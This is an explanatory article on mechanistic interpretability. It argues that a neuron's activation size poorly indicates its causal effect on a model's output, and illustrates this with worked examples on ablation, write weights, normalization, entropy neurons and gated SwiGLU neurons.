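# Why activation magnitude is a poor proxy for a neuron's causal role in a neural network

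## What is a neuron's activation, and why is its size read as meaning?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of small computing units called neurons. For each input, every neuron produces one number, its activation, and passes it to later layers. GPT-2 XL, a modest-sized language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons. No one assigned these neurons their functions. Training adjusted the network until its outputs were right, so researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks reach their outputs, have to work out afterwards what the parts do.

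Researchers can easily record a neuron's activation for any input. They often make the magnitude assumption, which is that a large activation means both that some concept is strongly present in the input and that the neuron matters a good deal to the output.

### From input to activation to output

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, usually along with a constant. The total is its pre-activation, which a nonlinear function converts into the activation. For years the usual function was ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero.

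Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The numbers 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 arrive at a neuron whose weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01:

(0.34 × 0.2) + (−0.02 × 0.4) + (1.01 × 0.6) = 0.666

ReLU leaves 0.666 unchanged. Another neuron in the same layer has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its pre-activation for the same input is about −3.02, so ReLU sets its activation to 0.

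The weights in this sum are the neuron's read weights, which determine how much each input contributes to its activation. A neuron also has write weights, which determine what it adds to the rest of the network. Feucht and Bau's example stops at the activation, but it can be extended. Suppose their first neuron sits just before the output of a network that sorts photographs by scene, and someone has labelled it "snow" because its activation is highest on snowy photographs. The network outputs a list of logits, one score per scene, which a last step turns into probabilities. If the neuron's write weights are +2 for "ski resort" and −1 for "beach", an activation of 0.666 adds 1.33 to the ski-resort logit and subtracts 0.67 from the beach logit.

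In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, most neurons do not write to the logits directly. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, a running state known as the residual stream. Attention layers carry information from one token's state to another's. Between them sit the MLP blocks, which contain the neurons. In the notation of Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, where x is the state, w_in the read weights and w_out the write weights, a ReLU neuron adds this vector to the state:

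ReLU(⟨w_in, x⟩) · w_out

The angle brackets stand for the weighted sum. Later layers take the altered state as input and add to it. At the end, the model converts the state into logits, one for each possible next token.

Recording an activation is observation. To find out what a neuron contributes, researchers have to intervene, and the simplest intervention is ablation: they replace the activation with zero (zero ablation) or with its average over a dataset (mean ablation), run the rest of the computation again, and compare. The resulting change in a chosen output is the neuron's causal effect, always relative to the replacement value. Zero ablation of the invented snow neuron lowers the ski-resort logit by 1.33. A real neuron of this kind exists in VGG-16, an image network, in a version for scene classification. There, Feucht and Bau report, zero-ablating a single unit that corresponds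 to "snow" cuts accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9–10%. (In such a network a "unit" usually means a whole filter, and its activation is a map with one number for each position in the image.)

### Three claims inside one reading

If someone sees a high value on the snow neuron and concludes that snow matters to this prediction, they are relying on three separate claims.

- *Detection*: a high activation shows that the concept is present in the input.
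- *Degree*: a higher activation shows more of the concept.
- *Influence*: a higher activation means a larger effect on the output.

Each can fail while the other two hold. Suppose the snow neuron also reaches high values on white bathroom tiles. Detection then fails, because a high value no longer indicates snow. But among snowy photographs, more snow may still produce a higher value, and the write weights pass that value on to the ski-resort logit whatever caused it.

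Only degree fails if the neuron is also sensitive to brightness. Every high value still comes from a snowy photograph, but a sunlit patch of snow in one corner yields 5 and an overcast slope that fills the frame yields 2. Only influence fails if the neuron perfectly tracks the presence and amount of snow but has write weights of zero, in which case its label would look flawless even though ablating the neuron would change nothing.

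Parts of this division are already in the literature. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for a part of a model to represent a concept. The part must be active on instances of the concept, and removing or manipulating it must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. The first condition is close to detection. The second is stricter than influence because it requires an effect specific to the concept, and a neuron can have a large effect of some other kind. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) has a similar pair of tests. The observational test checks whether a neuron activates on all and only the inputs that its description covers, and the interventional test checks whether the neuron causally mediates the described concept. Neither scheme has a separate test for degree,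 the claim that the word "magnitude" most naturally suggests.

### Why the assumption was reasonable

A ReLU neuron with an activation of zero is completely off, because it multiplies its write weights by zero and adds nothing. Its activation is never negative, so "active" and "positive" mean the same thing. To find out what the neuron contributed, researchers could ignore the inputs that left it at zero and look at the others, and it was natural to start with those that produced the largest activations.

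The activation also scales the neuron's write weights, so a snow neuron at 1.332 adds exactly twice as much to the ski-resort logit as it does at 0.666. This supports the influence claim when we compare a neuron with itself and it writes directly to the logits, but it doesn't justify ranking different neurons by their activations, because their write weights may differ.

The weighted sum measures how closely the input matches the neuron's read weights. Among inputs of the same overall size, the one that points in the same direction as the read weights produces the largest sum, so a high value does mean that the input resembles a pattern stored in the weights. But that pattern may not be one a person would call snow.

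The field's vocabulary also encouraged people to read an activation's size as meaning. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an influential article on images that activate neurons, suggests seeing logits as "the evidence for each class". *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* defines activations as "the numerical values of how much each neuron fired". The term "fired" comes from neuroscience, as do some of the field's methods. Feucht and Bau recount that in 2005 neuroscientists reported a cell in the human hippocampus that fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. Goh and colleagues later looked for the equivalent in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and identified a "Spider-Man neuron" largely from the inputs that activated it most. Feucht finds the analogy a little weird, and notes that one author of the 2005 study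 has since come to doubt that line of work.

### How activation size became a labelling method

The first systematic use in deep networks was in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009). Their networks predate the general use of ReLU. The neurons instead applied a sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and in one of the two network types a neuron's value tracked the probability of its being "on". Erhan and colleagues used a method they called activation maximization to search, among all inputs of a fixed size, for the one that gave a chosen neuron its highest value. They started from random pixels and repeatedly adjusted the image in the direction that raised the neuron's pre-activation, its value before the sigmoid is applied.

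Erhan and colleagues claimed only that the maximal input "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". For a first-layer neuron it is more than that, because the maximal input is a scaled copy of the neuron's read weights. This isn't guaranteed for deeper neurons, so they repeated the search from nine random starting points. Most runs ended at roughly the same image. They found this surprising and acknowledged that it might be specific to the small networks they used, which were trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels wide.

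It seems to have been specific to that case. *Feature Visualization* applied the technique to GoogLeNet, a much larger network trained on photographs, and a search that rewarded variety found cats, foxes and cars for a single neuron. The article also says that optimization generally yields "just one extremely positive example", whereas a dataset lets a researcher look at everything between the extremes. Freiesleben objects that activation maximization "sheds no light on the functional role of neurons". That is right, and it applies to every method in this part of the history, because they all examine what goes into a neuron and stop at the activation.

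Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaced researchers' visual judgment with a measurement. The method keeps only the positions in an image where a unit's activation is in its top 1%, and compares that region with the region that a human annotator (in later work, a segmentation model) has marked as, say, "snow". The score is the area where the two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. Freiesleben points out that the method required little overlap. A score of 0.04 was enough for a label, and even the best examples shown reached only about 0.30. The method also ignores how far an activation exceeds the cut-off, so it tests whether a unit detects a concept but discards anything the activation's size could have shown about degree.

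The choice of such a cut-off is a matter of convention, and it can change the data behind a label. In *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) ran 1,370 photographs through a scene classifier and tried three rules for dividing them, for each of 29 neurons, into images that activated the neuron and images that did not. Suppose a neuron's highest value is 12 and a photograph gives it 5. If "activated" means at least half the maximum and everything else counts as "not activated", the photograph is a negative example. If the half-maximum threshold stays but only photographs at exactly zero count as negatives, the same photograph is excluded from the comparison. If any value above zero counts as "activated", it is a positive example.

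For language models, the corresponding tool was the gallery of top-activating examples, which are the texts in a large collection that activate a neuron most strongly. Neuroscope, a website that the researcher Neel Nanda built in 2022, shows these texts for every neuron in a range of models. Gerstner and Schütze judge that studies of what makes a neuron activate are possibly the most common kind of neuron research. Some tools also show texts with weaker activations. OpenAI's Neuron Viewer, for example, includes texts from lower ranges, down to the bottom half.

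One person cannot read galleries for 307,200 neurons, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to read them. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts with the highest single activations and showed them to GPT-4, with each token listed beside its activation. GPT-4 wrote a short description of the neuron. A second model received only that description and predicted the neuron's activations on new text. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

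OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the same title that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. A good score is evidence only about what the neuron detects and to what degree, because the correlation between predicted and actual activations does not measure what the neuron writes. Bills and colleagues also tried scoring by ablation but relied mainly on the correlation.

Lee and colleagues also tested how much the activation values helped. One alternative prompt omitted them and gave the plain text followed by a list of the tokens in the neuron's top 10%. With GPT-3.5 writing the descriptions, the average score rose from 0.172 to 0.212. With GPT-4, it stayed at 0.174. So the explaining model didn't need the exact values as long as the prompt listed the tokens with high activations. This is some evidence that the labels depend more on whether a neuron activates than on how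 strongly. The evidence isn't strong, because Lee and colleagues suspect that the models simply perform worse when prompts are cluttered.

Later work kept the numbers and stated the assumption explicitly. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) adapted the procedure to models that take both images and text. Their prompt describes each neuron as looking for some particular thing and treats any non-zero activation as a find, which is the detection claim. It then makes the degree claim: "The higher the activation value, the stronger the match." *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) uses almost the same wording for features extracted from a model's attention layers by a separate training process. The original method also remains in use through Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*, an adapted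 version available to anyone browsing the site. *NeuronScope* (2026), which aims to separate the several meanings one neuron can have, still begins by collecting the texts that produce that neuron's largest activations.

Xu and colleagues, who describe their scaling as similar to that of Bills and colleagues, map a neuron's highest activation to 10 and every negative activation to 0. This would remove nothing from a ReLU neuron, whose activations are never negative. GPT-2 XL uses a smooth variant of ReLU whose output can be slightly negative, but never below about −0.17. Llama, Gemma and many other recent models have gated neurons, whose activations can be as strongly negative as positive, and a scale from 0 to 10 records all of those negative values as 0.

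## What decides how much a neuron changes the output?

A neuron's activation affects the output only through what the rest of the network does with it. To a first approximation, the effect of an intervention is the product of two numbers: how far the intervention moves the activation, and how much the output changes per unit of movement. If a is the recorded activation, a′ the value that replaces it and y the output of interest, then:

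change in y ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂y/∂a

The last term is the output's sensitivity to the neuron, the slope of y at the recorded activation. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses the product to estimate the neuron's causal effect with little compute. The estimate is exact if y changes along a straight line, but it can fail for larger changes in activation, for instance where the curve flattens out (saturation).

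Recording an activation gives only the value of a. Anyone who ranks neurons by this value assumes, usually without meaning to, that the replacement value is zero and that every neuron has the same sensitivity.

### Five neurons and one prediction

Suppose a language model is choosing between "Paris" and "Rome" as the next word, and the output we measure is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Five neurons are in the last MLP block, so no later layer uses their output. If we ignore normalization for now, each neuron's sensitivity is a constant that depends on how much more its write weights raise the "Paris" logit than the "Rome" logit.

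| Neuron | Activation | Weight on the logit difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 0.01 | +0.08 |
| B | −0.17 | −4 | +0.68 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.9 | +1.80 |
| D | 3.0 | 0.5 | +1.50 |
| E | 3.0 | −0.5 | −1.50 |

The five contributions add up to +2.56 in favour of "Paris". A has by far the highest activation but contributes the least. In magnitude, B's activation is 47 times smaller than A's, but its weight is 400 times larger, so B contributes 8.5 times as much. B's activation is negative and about as low as a GPT-2 neuron's can be, but its weight is also negative, so it pushes towards "Paris".

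Neuron A's weight could be small because its write weights are small, or because they are large but point in a direction that barely separates "Paris" from "Rome". The size of a neuron's effect depends on which outputs are compared. For example, a neuron that adds 5.01 to the "Paris" logit and 5.00 to the "Rome" logit per unit of activation has a weight of 0.01 for this pair, but it could matter a great deal to a choice between "Paris" and "banana".

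D and E have equal activations and opposite weights. Zero-ablating D lowers the logit difference by 1.5, zero-ablating E raises it by 1.5, and zero-ablating both changes nothing. Each neuron matters to this choice while the pair does not. (Redundant neurons cause a different problem, because one can make up for the loss of another.)

Real networks also contain neurons that are more active on one class while their weights favour the other. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) describes six such neurons in the circuit of a small transformer that separates elliptic curves of rank 0 from curves of rank 1. Large weights did not identify the useful neurons either. When the researchers took the neurons with the largest weights and summed activation times weight, the total separated the two classes essentially no better than chance.

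### What the activation is compared with

Zero-ablating C removes 1.8 from the logit difference. But if C's average activation over the dataset is also 2.0, mean ablation replaces 2.0 with 2.0 and changes nothing. The results differ because zero ablation measures everything C adds on this input, while mean ablation measures only the effect of C's difference from its average. A neuron that stays near 2.0 on every input acts like a constant. The network may depend on it even though its activation carries almost no information about the input.

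*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value because there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component. That seems right for a neuron like C, which may never be near zero in normal use. Zero ablation would then put the network in a state that never occurred in training. The objection is weaker for a ReLU neuron whose output is already zero on most inputs.

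Researchers also use other replacement values. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares zero and mean ablation with resample ablation, which takes the value from another randomly chosen input, and with optimal ablation, which uses the constant that damages the model's predictions least. Kramár and colleagues take the value from a chosen reference prompt, such as one with a different correct answer. If C's activation on that prompt is 0.5, the replacement lowers the logit difference by 1.35. The same activation of 2.0 can therefore have an effect of 1.8, 0 or 1.35, depending on the replacement value, and each is correct for its own comparison.

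### The same function with different activations

Suppose A is a ReLU neuron. If we multiply its read weights and its constant by 0.01 and its write weights by 100, its activation on this input falls from 8.0 to 0.08. Its weight on the logit difference rises from 0.01 to 1, so it still contributes +0.08. Its contribution is also unchanged on every other input, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) lists this rescaling among a network's symmetries, which are changes to its weights that don't change its function. The network's function therefore doesn't determine whether A's activation is 8.0 or 0.08.

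We can rescale gated neurons even more freely. Their activation is the product of a gate, which passes through a nonlinear function, and a plain weighted sum. The equations in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) let us multiply the plain sum by any number except zero, provided we divide the write weights by the same number. Multiplying by −1 turns an activation of 3 into −3 and flips the signs of the write weights, leaving the model's outputs unchanged. So we can't interpret even the sign of a gated neuron's activation without knowing its write weights.

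This freedom has limits in practice. GPT-2's smooth variant of ReLU does not allow exact rescaling, because its curve bends at a fixed place. Many models also train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which discourages very lopsided splits between read and write weights. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) examined eight public models, mainly their attention layers, and found that paired weight matrices were only mildly unequal, and that factors between 0.837 and 1.077 would have balanced them.

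Engineers rescale networks on purpose. Kim points out that some methods of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, first shift scale from the activations into neighbouring weights. Two copies of a model can therefore have different activations but give the same outputs.

Rescaling doesn't change the product in the effect formula, because if the activation grows by a factor c, the sensitivity shrinks by the same factor. Sensitivity alone is no more reliable than activation alone. Kim rescaled the attention heads of a text classifier without changing any of its predictions, then used gradient size to choose 22 heads to remove from each version. Four of the 22 differed between the two versions. After the removal, one version scored 50.92% and the other 94.84%.

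### Direct and indirect effects

The five neurons sat in the last block, so their vectors went straight to the logits. A neuron in an earlier block also has this direct effect, because its vector stays in the residual stream until the end. It has an indirect effect too, because it changes what later layers write.

Suppose D were in an earlier block and still added 1.5 directly. If a later neuron responded to D's vector by writing −1.2 to the logit difference, D's total effect would be only 0.3. Kramár and colleagues found cancellation like this in real models. Among the components in MLP blocks whose effects a gradient-based estimate had badly understated, two of the worst cases had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects.

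Such extremes are not typical. Among the components with any direct effect, the median ratio of direct to total effect was 0.77. Across all components the median was 0, so at least half had no direct effect. One reason is that a neuron acting on an early word can affect the prediction after the last word only through attention. For such a neuron, multiplying write weights by output weights, as in the table, gives its contribution to the prediction after the early word instead.

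The balance between the two kinds of effect changes with depth. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten mathematics problems, skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the later layers' outputs changed. Skipping a layer changed them a lot in the first half of the model but little in the second, although the second-half layers mattered about as much to the prediction for the current token. Skipping second-half layers only on earlier tokens barely changed the computation on later tokens, apart from some layers at the very top. A neuron in the second half can therefore matter for predicting the next word but have almost no effect on the computation for later words.

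### Normalization and neurons that regulate confidence

The example omits normalization, which nearly all transformers apply before each attention layer and MLP block and again before the logits. In LayerNorm, the version GPT-2 uses, the model subtracts the mean of the state's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale and offset. Llama models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction.

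Normalization makes every neuron's direct effect depend on the rest of the state. If σ is twice as large on another input, C's activation of 2.0 adds 0.9 to the logit difference instead of 1.8. A neuron can also change σ, which rescales every other component's contribution.

Suppose a sixth neuron, F, has a vector with no weight on any logit, at right angles to the state and three-quarters as long. By Pythagoras, adding it makes the state 1.25 times as long, and normalization then divides everything by 1.25. The logit difference drops from 2.56 to about 2.05. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only options, the probability of "Paris" would fall from 92.8% to 88.6%. The method used for the table would still give F a contribution of zero.

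*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed that some neurons work this way. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons in GPT-2's last layer with unusually long write weights and hardly any influence on the logits. They named them entropy neurons, because entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Stolfo and colleagues found that about a dozen of the 768 directions in GPT-2 Small have almost no effect on the conversion into logits, and that the entropy neurons write almost exclusively into those directions.

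To test whether the effect came through normalization, they mean-ablated six entropy neurons and 100 randomly chosen neurons on 25,600 tokens of text. They measured the change in prediction error twice, once letting σ change and once holding it at its original value. Holding σ fixed removed much of the entropy neurons' effect, in some cases leaving only a small fraction, but made no significant difference for the random neurons.

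One of these neurons fairly clearly keeps GPT-2 Small from making overconfident predictions. When a passage of 100 tokens appears twice in a row, the model predicts the second copy with high confidence. Stolfo and colleagues stopped the neuron from rising above its average activation on the first copy, and the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. Limiting confidence in this way slightly reduces accuracy on tokens the model gets right, but prevents large errors on tokens it gets confidently wrong.

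Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) studied the same question in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* by briefly retraining GPT-2 models to work with a fixed divisor in place of σ. Mean-ablating any of three entropy neurons raised the prediction error in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. The retraining itself may explain part of this change, since the neurons' effect also shrank, without disappearing, in a control model that kept LayerNorm.

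Baroni and colleagues also measured how much normalization distorts the usual shortcut for estimating direct effects, which multiplies a component's output by the output weights and treats σ as fixed. For attention heads in GPT-2 Small, the estimate differed from the true direct effect by 49% on average. Without LayerNorm, the error was zero, which follows from the arithmetic.

Long write weights are not a reliable sign of an entropy neuron. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, found that in Llama-3-8B these neurons have shorter write weights than other neurons. They also found that ablating entropy neurons sometimes changes the answer itself. They gave the model Phi-1.5 false statements such as "Paris is the capital of Italy" and asked it to complete the same sentence again. Some of its answers matched neither the false statement nor the fact the model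 had learned. Mean-ablating 12 entropy neurons switched 2.5% of those answers to the false statement, compared with 0.3% for random sets of 12 neurons.

### Why layers have no common scale

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the state usually grows through the network. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL between layers 5 and 41, or nearly a fivefold increase overall. They suggest that old information is hard to erase, because each layer receives only a normalized copy of the state, and easier to outweigh by writing new information at a slightly larger magnitude. In some of the models they checked, the state shrank over part of the network.

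Suppose a neuron in layer 5 and a neuron in layer 41 write vectors of the same length. Both vectors remain in the state until the final normalization divides them by the same σ, so their direct effects are scaled equally. Their indirect effects differ because the early vector makes up about five times as large a share of the next layer's input as the later one does. Adding a short vector to a long state barely changes the state's direction, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that the next layer's computation depends far more on that direction than on the state's size.

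Equal activations can produce vectors of different lengths. Heimersheim and Turner cite earlier measurements in which write weights grew with depth while read weights stayed about the same. Csordás and colleagues found that the layers of Llama 3.1 70B write more as the state grows, but less than proportionally. Their relative contribution drops sharply near the middle of the network and rises again in the last few layers.

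The scale of the state also depends on the model's design. If every layer's output has the same size and the outputs are independent, the state after n layers is √n times as large as one output, so after 100 layers it is ten times as large. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that divides the state by this square root to keep its size roughly constant. The scale can also vary from token to token within a layer. In GPT-2 Medium, the state at the first token is close to ten times as long as at other tokens, so a neuron that writes the same vector at both places changes the state's direction far less at the first token.

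### The same neuron in a different context

Outside the simplified example, every sensitivity varies with the input, partly because of the step that turns logits into probabilities. Adding 1 to a token's logit raises its probability to 73% if it started at 50%, but only to 0.27% if it started at 0.1%.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, separate this from the other influences. They consider a small push to the model's state in a fixed direction and ask how much it changes the total probability of the words that express a concept. To first order:

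change in probability ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how strongly the push changes the logits relative to one another, measured as a standard deviation weighted by the model's current probabilities. Responsiveness is how easily the concept's probability can move, and it is highest when that probability is near one half. Alignment is the correlation between each word's logit change and whether that word belongs to the concept's set. When alignment is negative, the push suppresses the concept.

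Shafran and Geva tested this on four language models and 50 concepts, using directions derived from texts with and without each concept. The push had 84% less effect when capacity was in its lowest quarter than when it was in its highest. Low responsiveness reduced the effect by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it. They did not test the write weights of individual neurons, but the derivation holds for any direction, including the fixed one along which a neuron writes.

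In one of their examples, the text reads "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", and the push is in a direction for "green". The model's output is more than three times as sensitive to the push at the final word as at earlier positions. But the alignment there is only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green" seven positions earlier, so the same push raises the probability of "green" as the next word 3.2 times as much at that earlier position as at the final word.

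## How can a negative activation push a prediction?

In the "Paris" and "Rome" example, neuron B pushed the prediction towards "Paris" with a negative activation because its weight was also negative. A ReLU neuron can't do this because its activation is never below zero. Most language models use other activation functions, some of which can produce negative activations of any size.

### GELU and SiLU just below zero

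GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. Another common smooth variant is SiLU, also called Swish. Gerstner and Schütze note that both work better than ReLU, and that many researchers attribute this to their smoothness, which makes training easier.

GELU and SiLU both multiply the pre-activation z by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on z. For GELU, the factor is the probability that a random number from the standard bell curve falls below z. For SiLU, it is 1/(1 + e^−z). If z is large and positive, the factor is close to 1 and the output is almost equal to z. If z is far below zero, the factor is close to 0 and so is the output.

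When the pre-activation is slightly below zero, GELU multiplies it by a factor that is still large enough to matter. At −0.5, the factor is 0.31, so the activation is −0.15. At −3, the factor is only about 0.001, so the activation is −0.004.

| Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.19 |
| −0.75 | 0 | −0.17 | −0.24 |
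| −1.28 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.28 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.14 |

GELU has a minimum of about −0.17 at a pre-activation of about −0.75, and SiLU has one of about −0.28 at about −1.28. To the left of the minimum, a more negative pre-activation produces an activation closer to zero, so two pre-activations can give the same activation. For example, GELU turns both −0.5 and −1.05 into roughly −0.15. In this range, the activation no longer measures how well the input matches the neuron's read weights, although the pre-activation still does.

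Suppose B is a GELU neuron and its weight is still −4. At a pre-activation of −0.75 it adds 0.68 to the logit difference, at −3 it adds 0.016, and at +1 it subtracts 3.37. So B favors "Paris" most when its pre-activation is slightly negative. At −0.75, zero ablation raises B's activation from −0.17 to 0, which removes the 0.68.

GELU dips only slightly below zero, so a pre-activation of just 0.28 gives a neuron a positive activation as large in magnitude as its most negative one. A single neuron therefore needs unusually large write weights to have much effect when its activation is negative, but many neurons together can have a substantial effect without them. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in each layer, and if 1,000 of them have activations of −0.1 and weights of −0.01 on some logit, together they add 1 to it.

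### Gated neurons and their four sign combinations

A gated neuron, whose activation can be as strongly negative as positive, has two sets of read weights, w_gate and w_in, and computes a weighted sum with each. In the common design called SwiGLU, it adds this vector to the state x:

SiLU(⟨w_gate, x⟩) · ⟨w_in, x⟩ · w_out

GEGLU is SwiGLU with GELU in place of SiLU. Noam Shazeer introduced both in 2020 and found that they improved transformers. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) names Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU, and Google's Gemma models use GEGLU.

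The gate, ⟨w_gate, x⟩, and the plain sum, ⟨w_in, x⟩, can each be positive or negative. The table gives an example of each combination for an invented neuron with a weight of −0.5 on some logit.

| Gate | Plain sum | SiLU(gate) | Activation | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +3 | 1.76 | +5.28 | −2.64 |
| +2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 | +2.64 |
| −1 | +3 | −0.27 | −0.81 | +0.40 |
| −1 | −3 | −0.27 | +0.81 | −0.40 |

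When the gate is positive, the activation has the same sign as the plain sum and can go as far below zero as above it. When the gate is negative, the activation has the opposite sign to the plain sum and is usually smaller in magnitude, because SiLU never goes below −0.28. It can still be large if the plain sum is large, as when a gate of −1.28 and a plain sum of −20 give an activation of 5.57. If the gate is strongly negative, the neuron is practically off. For example, a gate of −10 and a plain sum of 3 give about −0.001.

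We can't tell from the activation alone which combination of gate and plain sum produced it. An activation of +0.81 can come from a gate of −1 and a plain sum of −3, when the input points away from both sets of read weights, or from a gate of +2 and a plain sum of 0.46, when the input points towards both.

### A neuron that writes "again"

Gerstner and Schütze built GLUScope, a tool that analyzes the four combinations separately. They ran OLMo-7B, an open language model with SwiGLU neurons, on 45,734 texts from its training data, a little over 20 million tokens. For every neuron, they counted how often each combination occurred and stored the 16 texts with the most extreme values for each combination. They then looked closely at neuron 31.9634, in the last of the model's 32 layers.

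The neuron's write weights point almost in the direction that raises the logit of "again" and a few similar tokens. Both sets of read weights point roughly the opposite way, so a state that leans clearly towards "again" should make both the gate and the plain sum negative. Gerstner and Schütze expected the gate and the plain sum to have the same sign most of the time because the two sets of read weights are so similar. The activation would then be positive.

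The neuron's activation was usually negative, with a positive gate and a negative plain sum on 67.7% of tokens. The most negative of these activations, which reached −5.12, came mostly before adverbs such as "meanwhile", "instead" and "later". When both sums were positive, the activation reached 3.48, but the texts had no visible pattern. The highest value was on "door", followed by "often", and the next highest was on the end of "volcanoes", followed by "body". Texts with a negative gate and a positive plain sum were no easier to interpret.

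The pattern that matched the write weights appeared when both sums were negative, which happened on 17.34% of tokens. In these contexts, "again" was often the correct next token or a plausible one, for example after "once". The score for "again" is already high there, and the neuron raises it further.

These activations never exceed 1.58, so a ranking by size would put doors and volcanoes at the top of the positive list and adverbs at the top of the negative list, and the "once again" texts would appear in neither. Yet in the strongest case, one of the neuron's two sums must be large. SiLU of the gate is at least −0.28, so an activation of 1.58 requires a plain sum of −5.67 or lower.

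The large negative activations lower the score of "again" because they multiply write weights that point towards "again" by a negative number. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), who studied the same neuron earlier in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, suggest that it may keep "again" from competing with similar words such as "meanwhile". If so, the neuron most often suppresses the word that its write weights point towards.

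In the 2025 study, all of the neuron's activations have the opposite sign. The write weights point away from "again", and the activations in "once again" contexts are negative. The two versions differ only in that the activations and write weights are both multiplied by −1, which leaves a gated neuron's effect unchanged.

Gurnee and colleagues wrote in 2023 that GELU was "essentially the same activation as a ReLU", and said they would be excited to see case studies of mechanisms that depend on its negative values. Gerstner and Schütze describe neuron 31.9634 as, to their knowledge, the first such case for SiLU. Their evidence is good but incomplete, because they inferred the neuron's effect from its write weights without ablating it. This inference is fairly safe for a neuron in the last layer, since no later layer can respond to what it writes. But they chose this neuron because its write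 weights are easy to interpret, and the case doesn't show how many other neurons behave this way.

### Neurons that strengthen or weaken what they read

Neuron 31.9634 is what the 2025 study calls a depletion neuron, which writes roughly the opposite of a direction that it reads. An enrichment neuron writes roughly the same direction that it reads. To sort the neurons of 12 models, Gerstner and Schütze compared each neuron's read and write weights by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for opposites. They counted two directions as related if the cosine was above 0.5 or below −0.5.

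In the simple case of a ReLU neuron whose read weights match a state where the model is about to predict "review", a write vector in the same direction as the read weights makes "review" more likely, and one in the opposite direction makes it less likely. Two neurons that differed only in this way would have the same top-activating examples, and both would probably get the label "review".

A gated neuron can act in more ways, because its gate and its plain sum may read different things. Suppose the gate reads whether a verb comes next, while the plain sum reads the direction for "review" and the write weights point the same way. When the gate is positive, the neuron strengthens the tendency already in the state. If the state leans towards "review", the activation is positive and the neuron adds more of "review". If the state leans away, the activation is negative and the neuron pushes it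 further away. Gerstner and Schütze call this conditional enrichment. When the gate is slightly negative, both effects reverse and the neuron weakly opposes the existing tendency.

In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons wrote in a direction related to one they read, rising to half in layers 7 to 11. Over 80% of these neurons were conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, the median cosine between w_in and w_out was positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. A large activation near the end of a model is therefore more likely to come from a neuron that reduces what it reads. Gerstner and Schütze propose that the early neurons add related information, such as "Dublin" to a state that contains "Ireland", and that the late ones remove information that isn't needed to predict the next token. They had not yet tested this with ablations.

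OLMo-7B's neuron 30.10972, which promotes "when", is a direct example of a negative activation raising a logit, because its write weights point away from "when". If "when" is absent from the state, the gate is positive. If time-related words are also present, the plain sum is negative, so the activation is negative and raises "when". If time-related words are absent too, the activation is positive and lowers "when" further.

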